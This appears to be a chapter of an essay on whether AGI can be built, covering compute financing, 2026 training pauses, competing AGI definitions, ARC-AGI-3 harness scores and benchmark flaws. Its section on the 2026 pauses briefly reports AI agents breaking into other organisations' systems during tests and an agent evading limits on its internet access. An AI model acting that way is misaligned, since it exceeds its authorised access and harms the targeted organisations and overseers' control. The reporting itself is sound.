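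Companies can also borrow. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt and wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Google gave similar support for five data centres. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

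His evidence covers one company during a boom. A supplier's guarantee makes a loan safer only while the supplier is healthy, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, Broadcom and the lenders all at once. The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk AI companies take when they buy capacity before knowing how many customers they will have. They lose money if they buy too much and customers if they buy too little. So far they have mostly bought too little. Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in spring 2026, and its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May.

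For growth to last to 2030, revenue has to keep rising several-fold a year, and investors have to believe it will. Epoch AI lists a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons the trend would break. But a crash wouldn't necessarily end progress. AI funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and research recovered both times.

### Disasters

One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A war or an earthquake there could set AI back by years, because a chip factory takes years to build and depends on suppliers in many countries. But engineers elsewhere would still know how to make chips, and governments would have strong reasons to pay them to start again. A disaster would end progress permanently only if it destroyed that knowledge or left people too poor ever to use it again. Such disasters are possible, and advanced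 AI might cause one before it reached human level in every respect.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies chose to pause some of their training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

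On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Eight days later, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

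The American government refused to slow down. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Harris's claim that there is "no brake to pull" is therefore too strong. Two leading companies stopped valuable work while racing competitors, even though this set them back somewhat. But they paused only part of their work, and the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards. Spending also continued. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which included its pause, and Epoch AI found in November that this spending was growing fourfold a year.

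Competition also limits how long one company will hold back. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Such a company can delay its own models by a few weeks, but it can't stop the industry, and neither can one government unless the others join it.

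### Whether a delay changes anything

People who expect AGI can reply that a pause only delays it, and that somebody will build it eventually. A pause of a few weeks or even twenty years is consistent with that claim, since Chalmers's timetable runs to centuries.

People sometimes refrain from using an ability for a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, because many countries forbid it and few people want to try. AGI would be harder to prevent, since the rewards are far greater. Better algorithms would also weaken a ban on large training runs. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two in ten years. A ban on large runs would probably slow the discovery of such algorithms, but to last, it would have to cover research on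 them too.

How long a ban lasts depends on how the chance of a breach changes over time. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody breaks it, the ban has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two hundred. If the yearly chance starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, because inspectors get better or people lose interest, the ban has about a two-thirds chance of lasting forever. Even unlimited time therefore doesn't guarantee that somebody will build artificial general intelligence, and Prinz reads Chalmers correctly when he calls superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable".

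The reply that a delay changes nothing also fails if the shortage causing the delay never ends. A financial crash followed by a recovery would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, and so would a war or a ban. But suppose that, whatever method people tried, each generation of machines earned too little to pay for the next. Then people, like the climber who can't carry enough oxygen, would never have had the capacity to build AGI, and premise 3 would be false.

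## Whether human-level AI already exists

A working example would prove that AGI can be built. In September 2026 two prominent executives said that one already exists. Whether they are right depends on how AGI is defined. Machines met some definitions years ago but still lack abilities that other definitions require.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that "for me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold.

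A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post, quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that trained Astra and the 400,000 coming next. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

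The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both stood to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports, though he also thought it was "sort of" here. The two men's financial interest doesn't make their claims false, but nobody can check the claims without a threshold.

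### The academic case

Early in 2026, before Astra existed, four professors at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in a Comment for *Nature*. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist and philosopher David Danks argued that language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains their reasoning in a piece for the university.

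They begin with what general intelligence does not require. Nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so a machine needn't either. It needn't work as a brain does, and it needn't be superintelligent. What remains is breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues then look for evidence at three levels of difficulty:

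- At the level of Turing's test, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that the last is an unfair requirement because hardly any person reaches it. They answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories. In reply to the objection that models have no bodies, they note that the physicist Stephen Hawking did his later work almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser.

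The evidence for the first level is good but narrow. Another team at the same university found in 2025 that judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had told the model to play a particular character. Without that instruction it did much worse.

A bigger difficulty is that the comparison with people relies on abilities going together, as they tend to in humans but may not in machines. We can safely assume that a student who wins an olympiad medal will remember next week what her teacher told her today, but we can't assume this about a language model. GPT-5 could answer hard science questions but got Park's row of 108 ones wrong. Chen and colleagues can reply that people have odd gaps too, but an olympiad medal is still much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities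 than of a student's.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Comment, objects that the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although a system can have the first without being the second. An ordinary person has general intelligence but can't translate Finnish or design a bridge. A machine with the same abilities would have general intelligence in Chen's sense without being able to do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

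Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had claimed in 2023 that AGI was already here. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that this claim treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models did many things badly. If "general" means only breadth, those early models qualify. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI before companies adopted it, has used Astra and disagrees. He finds that it does what he could do, only faster, and lacks a creative spark.

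### The thresholds in use

OpenAI has defined AGI in two ways. Its charter describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere it speaks of systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the second definition means, and smarter at what. The charter's definition is more precise, but its threshold may be higher than it looks. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. A system that outperformed people at all of these jobs but could not do physical work would cover less than half of the country's work, measured by wages, or perhaps just over half if it also did the paperwork in other jobs.

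In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure part of this by having professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. By December, its model GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the experts about 71 percent of the time. The tasks were single assignments with clear instructions, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, whereas an employee also has to find out what needs doing and notice when the instructions are wrong.

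Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that rates breadth and level of performance separately. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent" AGI is as good as the median skilled adult across the same range, and higher levels match the top 10 percent, then the top 1 percent, then surpass everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging. The consultancy Forrester has its own definition of "competent", and announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra meets it.

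Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold for AGI than his company's researchers do. He has said that it should have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity behind new scientific theories. One test he has suggested is to train a model only on what physicists knew shortly before Einstein's theory of relativity, and see whether it comes up with the theory.

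*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities, each containing many narrow ones. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and each counts for 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored about 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper treats searching through notes as a way around this gap rather than as memory.

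This method deals with uneven abilities, because a high score in mathematics can't hide a zero for memory. But the equal weights are arbitrary. A system that reached 90 percent with no long-term memory might be a worse employee than one that reached 70 percent with some of every ability.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Because this definition is based on learning, it avoids the problem that nobody can do every cognitive task. Someone who can't translate Finnish could learn to, so she meets the definition.

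The AGI Society collected Astra's published scores to compare them with such proposals. The scores vary widely. Astra came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath but scored 72.6 percent on the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. For Turing's test, the Society had only results from earlier GPT models. The judgements in the last column below are based on this evidence and are not the Society's.

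| Threshold | What a system must do | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show breadth and depth like an individual person's | Yes, and so did earlier models |
| Google DeepMind, "emerging" | Equal or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of cognitive tasks | Yes, as chatbots did in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, "competent" | Equal the median skilled adult across that range, including learning new skills | Arguable. It is strong on most desk work but doubtful on learning that lasts |
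| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown. Its scores on practical tasks are middling, and it does no physical work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities | Probably not, because it still relies on notes for long-term memory |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Shown for one kind of puzzle game |
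| Hassabis | Have every cognitive ability that people have | No. It has not produced a theory on the scale he has in mind |

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra helped check it.

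### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the excitement about Astra came from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so has to try moves, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games, so a failure can't be blamed on an impossible puzzle.

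The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because ARC Prize wants to measure how quickly a system learns and not just whether it gets there. Under the rule published at the launch, the score for a completed level is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model used)²

up to a maximum of 100 percent. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores 25 percent for that level. Trying every move at random therefore earns almost nothing even when it succeeds. People lose points in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

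ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent. OpenAI suspected that the test setup was partly to blame for the low scores.

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It passes each new screen to the model, sends the model's moves back, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

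ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method of saving reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
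| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning was saved, Astra did nearly as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. When it had only its notes, it did far worse, even when it reasoned as much as it could. This suggests that Astra was limited in the standard harness mostly by memory, not by the difficulty of the games.

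Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to how people play, since they remember their plans from one move to the next. OpenAI's settings are also general ones that it uses in its products, and they contain no hints about the games. The higher figure seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do. The lower figure shows how much worse Astra does when it has to decide for itself what will be worth remembering, the weakness that critics of today's memory systems complain about.

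Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that The Next Web's own coverage had done the same. On the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. Other models may have more ability than their official scores show. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent with its own software. The company was measuring its own product, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's finding.

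ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. In the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to solve the games. Astra also made up a compact shorthand for each game, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The 99.9 percent run cost ARC Prize $18,817, enough to pay people for almost 1,500 attempts at a game.

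ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the real world often has neither. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers "a very specific part of AGI". He also said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and none of the scores in the table rules that out.

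### What is wrong with benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on other grounds that AGI is impossible, collect evidence that high benchmark scores can mislead. One of their main examples is SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. For years, companies advertised their models' programming ability with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people checked by hand.

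In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models, including other companies', could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory because the test questions or their answers had got into the training data, a problem known as contamination.

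Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, unless it guessed or remembered what the faulty tests required. The best models were already scoring around 80 percent. Some of the last few points that companies competed over may therefore have come from memorised answers, and some of the solutions marked wrong were correct.

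SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, includes non-public software to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith present the contrast as striking, but they acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder. The gap combines the effects of less contamination and harder tasks, and the scores alone can't separate them.

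Contamination is also difficult to detect. In one method, researchers hide one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Many wrong answers would be plausible, so a model that supplies the exact hidden answer has probably seen the question. Some commercial models could do this. But a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works reliably across all kinds of contamination, so an outsider can rarely rule it out.

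Companies can also raise a score without any leak. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved a rating 10 points up or down, the highest of the 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high.

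The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam marks are a worse guide to a class's ability if the whole school has spent a year practising old papers. ARC-AGI-3 scores could be affected in the same way, since companies knew the test's format and could practise on its public games for months before Astra came out.

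Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to think that the failures of benchmarks vindicate their claim that AGI is impossible. The audits weaken the evidence that general intelligence has arrived, but they are not evidence that it can't be built. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on benchmarks that resist contamination.

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. Its scored games are unpublished, and a player has to discover their unexplained rules to win. Astra won in fewer moves than most of the players who won. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a game with fixed rules is the sort of regular system they think machines can handle. That answer would be consistent with their theory, but their prediction would then apply only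 to open-ended surroundings, not to new material in general.

### Words and facts

Part of the dispute about AGI is over the definition, as it was when astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006. Chen and Hassabis could agree about everything a model can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Chen compares it with one ordinary person and Hassabis with everything people have ever been able to do. No experiment will settle that disagreement. Rebecca Johnson thinks the whole question is like this, and calls it "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

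The choice of definition still matters. Under Chen's definition, AGI can be built, since it already has been. But an intelligence explosion would require a machine that can design better machines, and a system may hold a sensible conversation on any subject without being able to do that. Someone who shows that AGI is possible under an easy definition can't then draw conclusions that depend on a harder one. Likewise, denying that Astra is AGI doesn't show that it is harmless, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without meeting Hassabis's definition.

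Other parts of the dispute are about measurable facts, such as whether a model can learn something on Monday and use it on Friday without notes, or whether it can finish most of the jobs that take people a whole day. OpenAI's own research agents still failed at most such jobs in October 2026. Testing the charter's definition would require giving machines and employees the same ordinary work for months and having judges compare the results blind. A benchmark score of 41.4 percent can't replace this test unless we also know how people score on the benchmark.

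Astra runs on silicon chips, and it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, write a legal document and solve research-level mathematics. Whether or not it counts as human-level AI, this removes much of the doubt that broad ability is possible without living tissue. It is still unclear whether the same methods will produce a system that can be trusted with a job for a year.

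## Whether human ability is an upper limit

A machine that could hold any job for a year would only match people. Premise 4 is that machines can go further. Few critics think that people are as intelligent as physics allows. More often, they doubt that "more intelligent than people" has a definite meaning, or that the gains beyond human level would be large enough to matter.

### Methods that can be extended

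Chalmers splits the step beyond human level into two premises. According to his extension premise, AI as intelligent as an average person will soon lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than anyone. According to his amplification premise, AI+ will soon lead to superintelligence. He argues for the extension premise like this:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will use an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
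2. They will then be able to improve it.
3. The improved method will produce AI+.

Chalmers thinks the second and third steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends mainly on the first. That step needs some support, because not every way of making an intelligent being is extendible. Parents who got better at producing babies would not have cleverer babies as a result, and a more accurate emulation of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But engineers can usually improve a program they wrote, and they can give a learning system more data, more compute or a better algorithm. Chalmers adds that an emulation would probably help researchers find an extendible method.

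The third step doesn't follow as easily as Chalmers suggests. A system slightly better than an average person is still far short of the most able people, so the method has to keep working through many improvements. A critic could say that human intelligence is at or near a level that is hard to exceed. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and that growth could have stopped because larger brains need more food, rather than because intelligence had reached a limit.

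### Speed, size and copying

A brain faces much tighter physical limits than a machine does. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200,000 kilometres per second. At 100 metres per second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could exchange signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does.

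| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | About 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second |
| Switching rate | A few hundred impulses per second at most | About 2 billion cycles per second |
| Size | About 1.3 litres | A building, or several |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to about a gigawatt |
| Passing on everything it has learned | Impossible | Seconds or minutes |

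The ease of copying machines may matter more than their fast switching, which does not guarantee fast thought. A network with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can send in 20 seconds. The copy has everything the original learned, whereas a second surgeon has to be trained.

Machines can also directly combine what they learn, whereas two surgeons can only talk to each other. Suppose two copies of a network read different books. The first copy's reading implies that a certain weight should rise by 0.02, and the second copy's implies that it should fall by 0.01. Both copies can raise it by the average, 0.005, and each then has a little of what the other learned. Companies already train large models this way, across thousands of chips.

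*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, points out that these advantages grow with compute. It estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. Even if no single system ever became more intelligent than a person, people could run millions of systems, each working much faster than a person.

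It is unclear how much such a crowd would achieve. Human organisations do well partly because their members know different things, and identical copies may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues treat the question as open. They also set a high standard for superintelligence, which must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

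### Games and mathematics

Machines passed the best people at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and training adjusted the network to suggest those better moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

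AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating people, and its play showed that human players were still a long way from the limit of the game after more than two thousand years of study. This result counters a worry about the extension premise, that a system trained on what people do can at best equal them.

Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so it was always possible to tell whether the program was improving. Mathematics comes closest to this among the sciences, because a computer can check some answers and proofs. The hardest tier of FrontierMath contains research-level problems written by mathematicians. The best model solved about 5 percent of them at the tier's release in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI. Somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so the score does not show that Astra can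 do mathematics that nobody else can. But hardly any mathematician could solve such problems in so many fields, so Astra probably has broader mathematical ability than any one person.

Open problems are a stricter test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of

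- the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately;
- an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s;
- a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that a certain function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The full hypothesis implies the same for every value above 1/2.

Mathematicians had not confirmed any of these results when OpenAI released them, and the independent panel that the company consulted has not endorsed them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

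Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This nearly rules out errors such as a wrong sign, but a mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they mean what mathematicians think they mean. Suppose someone means to prove a claim about all even numbers above 4 but types "above 4 and below 3" by mistake. No number fits that description, so Lean will accept almost any claim about them.

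The manuscripts are not yet strong evidence for premise 4. Many open problems remain unsolved because few people have tried them, so solving a few hundred could reflect patience more than superior ability. But generations of experts, including the best people in the field, have tried and failed to solve the famous problems, so a machine will have done something they couldn't if even one of the proofs of those problems survives review.

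### From some fields to nearly all

A superintelligence has to be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and victories in separate fields don't show that a system is. A program can quickly check the result of a game or a proof, but it can't do this for most work. Nobody can check a marriage counsellor's advice or a ten-year business plan a million times a day. In the mathematics release, people also chose the 4,000 problems, and choosing a good problem is a large part of a mathematician's skill.

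Weakness in one skill can cancel strength in the others. If a project needs ten skills and a machine is flawless at nine but succeeds at the tenth only one time in ten, it will finish about a tenth of its projects, fewer than a person who is merely competent at all ten.

Still, machines have passed the best people in several fields where engineers found a fast and reliable way to score results. If they find one for another field, the record so far gives little reason to expect progress there to stop at human level. The evidence is much thinner for fields without one. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a good way to score results the evaluation problem, and they expect it to get worse beyond human level because people can't easily judge work that is better than their own.

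### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that no intelligence is general. In his view, a mind is adapted to a particular body and surroundings, and most of what people achieve depends on tools and knowledge that their civilisation has accumulated. If so, a cleverer brain would make less difference than one might expect.

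Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a public argument about this in December 2025. LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general because people can't imagine the tasks they are unable to do. He supported this by counting. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern is one of

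2^(2^1,000,000)

possible rules. A brain whose connections take about 3 × 10^15 bits to describe can embody at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of them, which is practically none. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be best at everything, but a brain can in principle learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun is right about the count, though nearly all the rules he counts are random tables that no one would want to learn. His argument also supports premise 4. If people can do only a small fraction of what is possible, machines have plenty of room to do more, and LeCun expects them to.

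There is a formal way to put all minds on one scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed in 2007 to score an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × (expected reward in that environment)

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The agent with the highest possible score is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, and there is no evidence that people come near it. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the weights depend on the programming language. An agent could also earn a high score on tasks that nobody cares about.

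Chalmers's reply seems better because it doesn't depend on a single scale. It assumes that systems with more of some ability, which he calls *G*, can create systems with still more of it. Programming might be such an ability. It also assumes that a second ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises when *G* rises far enough. If both assumptions hold, both abilities will grow far beyond human level unless a defeater prevents this. The question for critics is then whether better programmers are also better scientists, or can at least build them, and experiments can help answer it.

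### Experiments and chaos

More intelligence may bring little benefit where thinking is not the bottleneck. Learning whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes about five years. The limit is stricter for chaotic systems, where intelligence cannot make up for missing measurements. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times finer extend the forecast by about a week, and measurements a million times finer extend it by about forty days.

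Intractable problems set similar limits. If each item added to a problem doubles the time needed to solve it, a machine with a thousand times more compute can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, suspects a deeper limit, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human writing inherits human concepts such as force and cause, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. If it can't, it may beat people only through speed and memory. To form new concepts, it would have to test them in the physical world, and could go only as fast as the experiments allowed.

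These limits apply to people too, so they restrict how far machines can surpass human ability but do not make it the upper limit. A machine may also get around some of them. Nobody can calculate perfect play in chess, yet programs with good approximations beat every grandmaster. Finding a protein's shape used to take months of laboratory work. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from the results of earlier experiments and now predicts many shapes in minutes. The limits still count against the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything at once. Genewein and colleagues make the same point, and do not claim that a superintelligence could cure ageing.

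### When each gain leads to a larger one

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than room above human level. Each improvement in AI has to help produce the next, and the size of the next matters:

next gain = *r* × this gain

The gains grow if *r* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, so *r* is 0.5. The table compares this with an *r* of 1.2, starting from an ability of 100.

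| Generation | Ability if *r* = 0.5 | Ability if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 123 |
| 3 | 118 | 141 |
| 5 | 121 | 200 |
| 10 | 121 | 953 |

When *r* is 0.5, ability never passes about 121. If the process began at the level of the ablest person, premise 4 would still be true, but only by a small margin.

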